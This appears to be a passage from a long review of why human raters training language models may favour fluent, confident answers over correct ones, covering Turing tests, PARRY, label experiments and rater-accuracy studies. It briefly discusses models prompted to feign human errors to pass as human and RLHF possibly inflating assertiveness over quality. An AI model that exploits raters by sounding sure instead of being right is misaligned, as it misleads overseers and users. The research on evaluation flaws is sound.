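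Raters often see two responses side by side, which could enlarge the effect because people are more sensitive to changes in ease than to a steady level of it. *Everything's Relative?* points out that few researchers have tested this directly. In the one earlier study it cites, ease affected people's sense of having seen something before about as much when each person saw both easy and difficult items as when each saw only one kind.

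### From good language to good thought

A reader may also treat the writing as evidence about the writer. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) describe a fallacy they call "good at language -> good at thought". People normally infer what others know and how they think from what they say. Someone who says "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" shows that they know a rule and can apply it. This inference usually works with people. The fallacy is to assume that anything that writes long, coherent text must have the knowledge and reasoning to match. Mahowald and colleagues think this fallacy led people to credit even ELIZA with intelligence.

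They distinguish two abilities that people conflate when they infer thought from fluent language. Formal linguistic competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", not "is". Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of what other people want. GPT-2, an early language model, continued the words "The meaning of life is" with "something simple that has nothing to do with who we are". The sentence is grammatical, but a charitable reader could spend time looking for a thought that may not be there.

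The case for separating language from reasoning rests on evidence from the human brain. Scans show a network of brain areas that responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in an adult brain do not show that language and thought develop separately. *Large Language Models* (2023) replies, in effect, that the distinction is useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain. A more awkward problem in applying this evidence to rater bias is that the patients with aphasia show that thought can survive without language, whereas the rater's supposed mistake concerns language without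 thought. The best example of language without thought is the language model itself, and how much it lacks changes with every generation. Mahowald and colleagues judged models up to GPT-4 to be near human level in formal English and patchy in functional competence. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) takes up the further question of whether the two abilities are separate inside a model.

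Mahowald and colleagues infer the fallacy from what people have claimed about chatbots and from how conversation normally works, but none of this measures how often readers commit it. Their account is still the most natural fit for the lease example. It implies that three well-organised paragraphs might impress a rater more than two words because the paragraphs display more ability.

### Lanier and the changed user

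Turing concluded from the Turing test that if the questioner cannot tell the machine from the person, it would be wrong to insist on a distinction once their identities are known. In his Pentium-era essay *Mindless Thought Experiments*, Lanier replies that the machine may have become more like a human, or the human may have become more like a computer. In his book *You Are Not a Gadget*, quoted in The New Atlantis, he says that you cannot tell whether the machine got smarter or "you've just lowered your own standards of intelligence".

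He thinks the human is more likely to have changed, because people are more mentally agile than software. His main example is the credit rating. People alter their financial habits to raise the score a program gives them, which makes a crude database look smart and authoritative. He adds that people suspend disbelief most readily about subjects they don't understand. They reject a program that makes silly decisions about household finance but accept one that teaches children, because nobody knows much about how children learn and because the children adapt to it.

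Lanier's conclusion about feedback also depends on the premise that a developer could package any "intelligent" program as an ordinary tool with the same capabilities. The only difference would be what users think they are dealing with. When a tool fails, users blame it and complain, but they are more inclined to adjust themselves when a supposedly intelligent program fails. Its designers therefore receive less useful criticism, and the program improves more slowly than it would as a plain tool.

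Lanier argues for this but doesn't measure it. People are more agile than software, so they could have adapted to it, but that doesn't show that they did. He claims that the same capabilities could come in either package. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same program under different descriptions and counting their complaints, but Lanier reports no such experiment. A reader commenting at The New Atlantis objected that listeners always supply much of the meaning in a conversation. On this view, students who made sense of ELIZA's replies were doing what they do with everyone, without lowering their standards.

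The argument also fits feedback from ordinary users better than feedback from paid raters. A company pays its raters to find fault, and they have little reason to adapt to the model, but ordinary users do. A tenant who gets a bad answer about the boiler may reword the question until a good answer appears, and then vote for that one. The developer receives the favourable vote but may never learn about the earlier failures.

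### When leniency cancels out

Suppose Lanier is right and raters do expect less of machines. If a rater adds the same allowance c to both responses, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(response 1 chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−((u1 + c) − (u2 + c)))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u1 − u2)))

The allowance cancels out, however large it is, under this rule and any other in which the choice depends only on the difference between the values. A reward model trained on these choices would be the same if every rater had been strict.

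Leniency can distort the choice in two ways. The rater may be more lenient towards the more polished response, so that the allowance is g × polish instead of a constant. With value defined as before, as a × correctness + b × polish, the difference becomes

a × (correctness1 − correctness2) + (b + g) × (polish1 − polish2)

so the leniency acts exactly like an extra liking for polish. Or the rater may care less about errors because a machine made them, which reduces a. This could happen with perfectly even-handed leniency, if the rater decides that both answers are good enough for a computer and stops checking.

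Take a rater with a = 1.0 and b = 0.6, who picks the plain, correct answer over the polished, wrong one 60% of the time. An equal allowance for both answers leaves this at 60%. Extra leniency of g = 0.6 towards polish brings it down to 45%, and so does a fall in a from 1.0 to 0.4. To distinguish these last two cases, an investigator can use answers that are equally polished. The rater who favours polish still picks the correct one 73% of the time, while the one who has stopped caring about errors manages only 60%. (These numbers are again invented.)

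When raters judge one response at a time, there is nothing for the allowance to cancel against. Let t be the value at which the rater is equally likely to accept or reject a response, and let

P(accepted) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + c − t)))

With t = 1.0 and no leniency, our rater accepts the polished, wrong answer (value 0.6) 40% of the time. Raising leniency c to 1.0 increases this false positive rate to 65% but leaves the paired choices unchanged. The increase in c has the same effect as lowering t by 1.0, so leniency does lower the rater's standard here. An interface that lets raters reject both responses would also reveal the change, because a lenient rater would use that option less often.

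The same reasoning applies to the other mechanisms. Politeness towards the machine, or a belief that it has a mind, affects the choice only if one response provokes it more, for instance by expressing sympathy about the cold flat. Ease of reading and displays of ability can decide a comparison because they vary between responses. But when two current models both write faultless English, any advantage must come from features that still differ, such as length, layout or confidence.

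Single responses are therefore the better place to tell the mechanisms apart.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Human touches, such as a voice, raise trust in the same answer | The raters who trust it more also say that the model has a mind |
| Mindless social rules | Raters treat the model as they would treat a person | They do so while denying that it has a mind, and less as it becomes familiar |
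| Processing fluency | Anything that makes a claim easier to take in makes it seem truer | Clearer print raises truth ratings for identical words, whoever the author is |
| Good language, so good thought | Skilled prose raises the rater's estimate of what the author knows | The effect disappears if raters learn that the author copied the prose from a template |
| Lowered standard | Raters accept from a machine what they would reject from a person | Raters point out the fault themselves and accept the answer only under the machine's name |

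## Experiments on how people judge a machine as a machine

In most experiments that label the same text as written by a person or by a machine, people rate it slightly lower when they think a machine wrote it. Older research provides only weak evidence that people go easy on machines. Judges in Turing-style tests often take programs for people, but they can do so and still think poorly of the programs' answers. In a well-known experiment from the 1990s, students were apparently polite to a computer, but a larger repeat did not reproduce the result.

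### Psychiatrists who could not spot the program

In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University built PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. PARRY searched each sentence for hostile or friendly wording and adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust. It then picked a reply from prepared lists. An insult raised the anger score, and a high score could lead to a hostile retort.

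In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) tested whether experts could identify PARRY from transcripts of its conversations. Eight psychiatrists had each interviewed PARRY and a real patient over a teletype, without knowing that either was a program. The researchers mailed pairs of these transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of each pair came from a program, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 right out of 67.

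Playing a paranoid patient helped PARRY, much as playing a therapist had helped ELIZA. When an interviewer asked why people stared at it, PARRY replied, "What about my looks?" A psychiatrist might read this as a suspicious man taking offense. Colby and Hilf conceded that their program would fail a stricter test in which expert judges conducted the interviews themselves.

A further experiment showed that the original test was easy to pass. In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) had a program print PARRY's replies at random, whatever the interviewer typed. They paired its transcripts with those of patients and sent the pairs to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 were right and 35 were wrong, so they did no better than chance at telling the program from a patient.

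The psychiatrists did notice that the random program's replies did not fit the questions. Asked to rate how badly each "patient" failed to understand language, they gave the program an average of 2.8 and the real patients 0.5, although only about 25 psychiatrists supplied these ratings. But a very disturbed person might also reply like that, so they could not tell from this which transcript came from the machine.

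Taking the program for a person could even lower a judge's opinion of it. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) report in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* that three clinicians who interviewed early versions of PARRY diagnosed brain damage. The program had given irrelevant answers because it could not follow what they typed. The clinicians mistook these answers for a patient's symptoms, but they did not overrate the program's understanding.

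### Programs that pass by making mistakes

Colby's team did not tell its interviewers that a program was involved, because people who suspect a program tend to ask questions designed to expose it. Later experimenters have wanted such questions. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each participant chatted with one unseen partner and then decided whether it was a person. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%.

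ELIZA is a useful baseline because it shows how readily people accept almost any program that answers them. Its score of 22% is not negligible for a program that matches keywords, but most people were not fooled. Some of those who were may have thought ELIZA was too crude to be a modern AI.

Preference raters mostly read text instead of questioning its author, so a Turing test that uses transcripts is closer to their work. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) collected conversations in which students questioned either another student or a program for up to five minutes. They gave 50 other participants 50 transcripts each. These readers were right 60% of the time and the questioners 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024) found that readers did considerably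 worse than questioners, but it recruited the two groups from different populations.

The readers' verdicts depended heavily on how the researchers had instructed the model.

| Conversation partner | Readers' verdicts of "human" |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to write casually and make errors | 84% |
| Real people | 73% |
| GPT-4o, told to be sarcastic and moody | 64% |
| GPT-4o, told only to persuade the other party that it was human | 30% |
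| ELIZA | 12% |

GPT-4o had the same knowledge in all three roles. When it wrote in its own style, most readers recognized it as a machine, and their reasons included excessive formality and perfect grammar. When it misspelled words, readers judged it more human than the actual people. One reader was completely certain that GPT-4o was a person because it used "hbu" and "prob", texting abbreviations for "how about you" and "probably".

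Polish can count against a program in a Turing test, so these tests are a poor guide to the suspected bias in preference ratings, which is thought to favour polish. A model could become better at passing for human by writing in a less polished way that would lose it preference comparisons.

Jones and Bergen also ran a three-party Turing test, in which the questioner talks to a person and a program and must choose between them. When the researchers gave GPT-4.5 a human character to play, questioners took it for the person 73% of the time. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models passed as human by making the kind of mistakes a person would make rather than by showing knowledge. He thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

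People also make the opposite error and take a human for a machine. Researchers call this the confederate effect, after the hidden humans, or confederates, in chatbot contests. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, two judges rated each of the two confederates "definitely a machine". Participants in Jones and Bergen's two-party test judged a third of the real people to be machines. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, which should be compared with the 67% for real people rather than with 100%.

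People seem to consider social behaviour as well as prose when judging whether they are dealing with a machine. In informal trials, Colby and colleagues found that ordinary judges could not distinguish a person who joked around or broke the usual rules of conversation from a program with a limited grasp of English. In a study by Rathi and colleagues, one reader was certain that a real student was an AI, partly because the student had brought chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party with friends.

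Neither error measures how far people trust an answer. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) points out that a Turing-like test aims to find out whether responses can be told apart, not whether they are correct. A judge who reads the three tidy paragraphs that wrongly make the tenant pay for the boiler may correctly conclude that a machine wrote them and still believe them. Another judge may wrongly think a person wrote "The landlord", but that mistake does the tenant no harm. In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, readers who thought language models more intelligent were not detectably better or worse at spotting them, though 50 readers are too few to reveal a weak relationship.

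Readers can also rate human and machine text differently when they identify the author at close to chance. The Decoder's *ChatGPT passes Turing test for psychotherapy, study says* describes an experiment in which 830 people read written replies to therapy patients. They correctly identified 56.1% of the replies by human therapists and 51.2% of those by ChatGPT, yet they often rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic. Since they could barely tell who had written each reply, the higher ratings must have come mostly from the wording.

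Readers used to expect much less of machine text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues asked untrained evaluators whether a person or a language model had written stories, news articles and recipes. The evaluators did no better than chance with GPT-3's text, and brief training raised their accuracy to 55% at most. The reasons they gave often contradicted one another, and many underestimated what the models could write. Someone who expects clumsy sentences from a machine may well be impressed by smooth ones, and this is one way raters could come to hold machine text to a lower standard. But most evaluators in 2021 had never used a chatbot that wrote well, so this expectation is probably much rarer among raters today.

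### A computer that asks about itself

If a colleague asks what you thought of their talk, you will probably be kinder than if someone else asks. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people treat computers the same way. They had 30 participants work with a computer and then rate it on the same computer, on an identical one, or on paper.

According to Heyselaar, who later repeated the experiment, the computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on the first date, and then gave a twelve-question test. It told all the students that they had answered the same eight questions correctly. It also praised its own teaching, so that the polite response would be obvious. Students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, including "competent", "friendly" and "fair".

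In the original experiment, students gave an average rating of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on an identical computer in another room. The difference is very large, about one and a half standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much individual ratings spread around their average). Ratings on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. But each group had only ten students, and small experiments that find large differences often overestimate them.

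In Heyselaar's repeat with 132 people, the average rating was 5.7 in both groups, with about the same spread. The repeat was large enough to detect an effect close to the original in size, but by a rough calculation, its result is still compatible with a small politeness effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

Another possible explanation, according to Heyselaar, is that people now assume computers are connected to each other. Students who moved to the second computer may have thought that the first would receive what they wrote, and so been polite to both. Both averages are close to that of the polite group in the original experiment, but this is weak evidence because students at a Dutch university three decades later might give different ratings for many other reasons.

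Other experimenters have directly compared how people treat machines and humans, and found differences. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to impress or appease an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer. *One size fits all?* reports that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

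Even if the original politeness effect was real, it concerned what students told a computer about itself, and they may have privately thought less of it. A contractor who fills in a form for the developer is more like the students in the other room. A user who clicks a thumbs-up beneath an answer is closer to telling the assistant about itself, especially if the assistant has just asked whether the answer was helpful. If politeness to machines affects training data at all, it is more likely to do so through those clicks than through paid comparisons.

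### The same words under two names

Experiments that change only the author's label come closest to testing the lowered standard. The largest set, reported in *The authenticity penalty*, consists of 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. The researchers preregistered all 16, recording their plans in advance. Participants read stories and other creative pieces that they believed came from an AI tool, a person, or the two working together. In 14 of the 16, the AI label significantly lowered their ratings.

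The penalty extends beyond fiction. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues tested rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell the human texts from the machine ones when they were unlabelled. Once labels were added, raters favoured the text marked "Human Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels, so they were evidently responding to the label.

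*Label Effects* also reports that people trusted the same information more when it was labelled as human. From eye-tracking data, the researchers concluded that participants relied heavily on the label when deciding what to trust. AI judges also rated content as more trustworthy under the human label, which matters for developers who use such judges to compare human and machine text.

Averaged over many experiments, the penalty is small. In pooled results, labels that mention AI lower consumers' responses by about 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who did not see the label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Pooled results from 31 studies of news also show a small but statistically significant loss of credibility.

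Results vary widely around the average. Based on the same consumer results, we would expect a new experiment to find anything from a reduction of 1.2 standard deviations to an increase of nearly 0.8. Saying without qualification that people dislike AI text therefore isn't very informative, and the exceptions deserve as much attention as the average.

Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes an experiment in which about 1,500 people in the United States read an argument by GPT-4o on one of four policy questions, such as whether to allow drug imports or pay college athletes. Some saw an AI label, some a human label and some no label, but the arguments persuaded all three groups about equally. The researchers had chosen topics on which few people hold firm views. Readers can also judge an argument by the reasons it gives, whereas readers of a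 short story may care whether anyone lived through something like it.

Another experiment found that labelling posts as AI-generated made people rate accurate posts as less credible and false posts as more credible. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, the researchers Lin and Zhang took health rumours and their corrections from an official Chinese fact-checking site and had GPT-4 rewrite them as posts for Weibo, a Chinese social network. Half the posts were accurate and half repeated the rumours. The Debrief reports that 433 people each rated the credibility of eight posts on a five-point scale.

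The label shrank the margin by which people rated true posts above false ones. This is more troubling than a uniform penalty, such as half a point off every rating, which would have left the margin unchanged. The label acted like a reduction in *a*, the weight that correctness has in the verdict, although the experiment did not measure choices between pairs.

The result may not apply directly to raters, because the notice was a red warning at the top of a social media post and the participants were not paid to check facts. They may also have moved their ratings towards the middle because they were unsure what the warning implied, which would produce the same pattern without any belief about what AI knows. Another team would need to replicate the effect with ordinary questions and answers before it could support strong conclusions.

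Together, the label experiments suggest that people don't generally judge machines by a lower standard. If they did, they should rate a story higher when it is labelled as a computer's work, but they mostly rate it lower. The experiments also count against a general tendency to credit machines with superior knowledge, which should make the same news report more credible when it is attributed to a machine.

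This argument has a gap, because most of the experiments asked for ratings, whereas a lowered standard concerns what people will accept. An editor might give a machine's summary and a journalist's summary the same three out of five, but publish the machine's and send the journalist's back for revision. The ratings alone would not show that the editor had applied a lower standard to the machine.

The small average effect fits quite well with the remaining explanation, that raters rely on fluency instead of checking. But an experiment that changes only the author's name cannot show how much of the credit raters gave was due to the prose.

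### Machines that talk like people

People can also see a machine as more or less human when they know it is a machine. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn and colleagues showed 2,165 people in the United States answers from a simulated language model. Everyone read the answers, and some people also heard them spoken. The system referred to itself either as "I" or as "the system". People who heard a voice saw the system as more human and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised accuracy ratings, but only in one of the contexts tested.

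The voice result supports the theory that humanlike features lead to over-attribution, since a voice does not make an answer more accurate. But most text comparisons have no voice, and first-person wording, which raters see all the time, had a much less consistent effect.

A friendlier writing style seems to affect people's feelings about a chatbot more reliably than their beliefs about its knowledge. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeats a 2019 experiment on "conversational human voice", a personal and informal way of writing. The style again increased social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019, as one would expect if chatbots are losing their novelty. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* adds that social presence can in turn influence trust. Even so, someone could enjoy talking to a chatbot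 and still want evidence for its answers.

### Raters who know that both answers are a machine's

Raters who compare two models' answers know that a machine wrote both, so a uniform penalty or allowance for machine authorship doesn't affect their choice. The strong preference for human labels in Zhu and colleagues' experiments is therefore little help in predicting which of two AI answers a rater will pick. The use of AI is also obvious to raters, and some evidence suggests that making it more prominent weakens the label's effect on perceived accuracy.

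The bias does not cancel out if the two answers carry different model names. A rater who sees that one answer comes from a famous model and the other from an obscure one may respond to the name, much as Zhu and colleagues' raters responded to the label "Human Generated". The French comparison site compar:IA avoids this by hiding the models' names until after the vote. The bias can also return if a developer mixes human-written answers with generated ones. Even without labels, raters may try to guess which answers are human-written, and the transcript experiments suggest that they would rely on grammar and tone and often guess wrong.

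Human-like cues do not cancel out between two answers either, because one may say "I'd be annoyed about that boiler too" while the other only cites the lease. Cohn and colleagues' results suggest that people could rate the first-person answer as somewhat more accurate in certain contexts, though their participants judged one system at a time. Large collections of real votes are better evidence of whether raters generally prefer that tone.

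The most worrying possibility for paired comparisons, raised by the health posts, is that people become worse at separating true claims from false ones when they know a machine wrote them. If this happens to raters, it affects their judgement of both answers, so hiding the models' names will not help. The usual experiment is also hard to run, because raters who must know that the answers are generated cannot be in the unlabelled group. An experimenter could still give the same pairs to other people without mentioning AI and count how often each group chooses the correct answer.

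## Experiments that compare raters' verdicts with the facts

Several teams have checked raters' verdicts against an independent judgement of which answers are right, first for machine translation and later for language models. Raters mostly preferred correct answers. But crowdworkers overlooked many factual errors, especially in answers that sounded confident, and people with more expertise often judged the same material differently. Most of the experiments on language models varied confidence or length, so there is little direct evidence about fluency.

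### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

Hosking and colleagues collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four 2023 language models. One group of raters answered yes-or-no questions about whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, behaviour unsuited to a chatbot (such as offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of what the user supplied, and self-contradiction. The researchers kept this group out of the separate group that scored responses from 1 to 5, so the list of errors could not influence those scores.

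They then used Lasso regression to predict the scores from the reported errors. This method gives each kind of error a weight, which is the expected fall in the score when that error is present, and sets the weight to zero if the error hardly improves the prediction. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresentations had much smaller ones.

The people giving the scores may have cared more about truth than the regression suggests. The regression used errors that other crowdworkers had reported, and those reports were less reliable for factual errors than for refusals. The crowdworkers agreed closely about refusals, which are easy to see (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less about factual errors (0.64). A badly measured error can't predict a score well, even if the people giving the scores care about it a lot.

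Four kinds of error, including bad grammar and spelling, had no weight in the regression. They were also the rarest, so the result is almost no evidence of whether raters would penalise them.

As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters gave it the lower score more than 97% of the time, so most of them were evidently reading. They also marked such responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. Pairing a response with the wrong prompt doesn't make its facts less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. This looks like a halo effect, although one caused by relevance rather than polish.

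### Answers written to sound sure

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added a hidden instruction to each prompt. They told the model to respond authoritatively, as if it were very knowledgeable; to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar; to use simple words, as if for a child; or to use complex, technical language. A third group of raters confirmed that the instructions changed the responses as intended.

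The researchers themselves labelled 300 responses for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. Their results for factual errors exclude responses in which the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Responses that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Responses that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
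| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most factual errors in the cautious responses and the fewest in the authoritative ones, but the researchers found errors in about twice as many authoritative responses as cautious ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers reported errors in cautious responses at more than half the researchers' rate, but in authoritative responses at less than a tenth of it. Misrepresentations of the user's material followed the same pattern.

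Complex language had no similar effect, as crowdworkers marked about as many errors in the complex responses as in the simple ones. This suggests that raters don't simply infer knowledge from impressive prose, because technical vocabulary should then have hidden errors too.

The design has some weaknesses. The models wrote a new response for each instruction, so the authoritative responses may have contained errors that were harder to spot. The researchers' sample had only about 60 responses per instruction, with about a dozen errors among them, and the researchers knew what they hoped to find. They call their labels a useful estimate but concede that they are not strictly unbiased. They also combined the crowdworkers' answers by majority, so an error that only one rater in four noticed counted as missed. That would make crowdworkers look worse under every instruction, but it doesn't easily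 explain why the gap grew when the responses sounded more confident.

The instructions told the crowdworkers to check claims using Google or Wikipedia. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, at a typical rate of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. At that speed, a rater has to choose which claims to look up, and a confident tone may well discourage checking.

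Lower standards among raters do not explain these results well. Raters had to say whether the response was factually incorrect, so a rater who noticed a mistake and forgave it should still have answered yes. It is harder to tell whether raters credited the chatbot with special knowledge or would have trusted the same confident tone from anyone, because they knew that a chatbot had written every response and had no human author to compare it with.

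### Does assertiveness raise the score?

Responses that one group of raters found more assertive tended to get higher quality scores from another group. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between how complex the language was rated and the quality scores was 0.53.

The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores. Good answers may sound more assertive because their writers know the subject. Someone who knows how to make sloe gin, for example, can simply list the steps. The rating question made this problem worse because it was headed "Persuasiveness" and asked how assertive *and persuasive* the response was. A complete, sensible answer is more persuasive than a poor one, whatever its tone.

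The hidden instructions provide better evidence of cause, because the researchers chose who would see which version. Responses written to sound authoritative scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and responses written to sound uncertain scored lowest. But the instructions changed content as well as tone. When the researchers told Cohere's model Command 52B to sound unsure, it said it did not know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, so a rater would have been right to mark that response down.

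Hosking and colleagues also found that, at a given quality score, responses from Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat were more assertive than those from the other models. Meta had used RLHF, in which the model generated new responses during training, whereas Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without this step. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have increased Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality, but they call the evidence preliminary. The companies also used different base models and data, and two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere, whose model was the most humble. Command 52B scored higher on average than Llama 2, 3.72 against 3.52, so raters evidently don't need an answer to be assertive to like it.

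### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled the errors more directly. They asked GPT-4 to answer 40 general questions correctly, with different numbers of factual errors, or in the style of an English learner who makes spelling or grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each version at about 100 words and at about 50. Wu and Aji then read all the answers and edited any that lacked the intended faults.

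In one experiment, 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons, each between two answers to the same question. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200. The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also acted as judges.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. An answer rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of comparisons between the two, counting a tie as half a win. The ratings for the 100-word answers were as follows.

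| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

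The crowdworkers, the experts and both models all ranked the fluent, correct answer above the fluent, wrong ones. The crowdworkers did so by a small margin. Their ratings imply that the correct answer would win about 59% of comparisons with the answer containing three major errors, while the experts' ratings imply about 83%.

The ratings allow a rough estimate of the weights in the earlier formula, u = a × correctness + b × polish. Suppose that three major errors reduce correctness from 1 to 0, and that bad grammar does the same to polish. Dividing each difference in Elo points by 174 puts it on the formula's scale. Both *a* and *b* are then about 0.4 for crowdworkers, while for experts *a* is about 1.6 and *b* about 0.3. Experts therefore disliked bad grammar about as much as crowdworkers did but reacted much more strongly to errors. Given one answer that was true but ungrammatical and another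 that was fluent but badly wrong, crowdworkers would pick the true one about half the time and experts about 78% of the time. The estimates are less certain for experts, who judged very few pairs.

Wu and Aji conclude that judges treat factual errors more leniently than bad grammar or brevity, but their table only partly supports this. Experts rated the ungrammatical but true answer above the answers with several factual errors, though slightly below the one with a single minor error. GPT-4 penalised bad grammar more than three major errors, so a developer who replaced the crowdworkers with it would have got ratings that were far more sensitive to factual errors but penalised language faults even more heavily than the crowdworkers did.

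Length misled the crowdworkers more than grammar did. They rated the correct 50-word answer at 970 and the 100-word answer with three major errors at 1025. By these ratings, the longer answer would win about 58% of the time. By the experts' ratings, the correct answer would win about 69% of the time.

Some of the planted errors were obvious. In one example, the advice for dealing with stress included drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. A rater could doubt that advice without looking it up, so lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Many crowdworkers may have read carelessly or chosen almost at random, even though the form made them wait 20 seconds before submitting. Random choices would push all the ratings towards 1000 and look like indifference to truth, but they would not produce a preference for longer answers.

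Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgements of accuracy. Crowdworkers still rated short answers with major errors at 955 for accuracy and short, correct ones at 963. If they had noticed the errors but considered them unimportant, asking about accuracy separately should have widened the gap. It seems more likely that they missed the errors.

### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

Research on translation separates fluency from adequacy, which is how well a translation preserves the meaning of the original. Someone who can't read the original can judge the translation's fluency but can't check its adequacy. Similarly, a rater can't check whether a model has described a lease accurately without reading the lease.

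Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people in the United States five translated news passages, supposedly from one system, and asked how much they trusted it. The fourth passage differed by group. One group saw a good translation, one a clumsy translation, and one a fluent translation that gave the wrong meaning. All the other passages were good translations. After rating each passage, participants saw a human translation of it and could revise their rating.

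Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, then recovered after the next good one. After the misleading translation, it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the group that saw only good translations. Readers did not lose trust in the misleading translation itself, even after seeing the human version.

Martindale and Carpuat's pilot is one of the few experiments to vary fluency itself, but it used only one example of each fault. The clumsy translation was also fairly inaccurate, and about half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it. They may have distrusted it because they couldn't use it. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether readers of the misleading passage noticed that the human translation contradicted it. Those readers may have missed the error, or they may have noticed it and judged the fluent passage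 by a lower standard.

### Professionals and crowdworkers

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers and professional translators to rate the same news translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. Most of the translations came from leading 2020 systems, and people wrote the rest. The professionals did not know which were which.

For English into German, crowdworkers and professionals gave the best human translation similar average scores (5.31 and 5.16), but the professionals scored the best machine translation much lower than the crowdworkers did (3.95 against 5.11). For Chinese into English, the crowdworkers scored a machine translation highest, while the professionals ranked both human translations above all the machine translations.

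A separate pool of professionals, who saw the whole document and marked individual errors, also ranked every human translation above every machine one. In German, the best machine translation received about three times as many penalty points for accuracy as the best human one, but only about twice as many for fluency. A reader who relied on fluency would therefore have underestimated the difference in quality.

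The crowdworkers were generous mainly to the machines, perhaps because they missed faults that happened to be more common in machine output. They probably weren't applying a lower standard to machines, since the design gave them no reason to treat the two kinds of translation differently. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a similar result from a study of 11 languages, in which crowdworkers rated machine translations higher than professionals did for both fluency and adequacy. The researchers thought that people without training miss subtle differences and tend to accept a translation when it is hard to improve. The second reason has more to do with the effort of improving a translation than with believing it is good.

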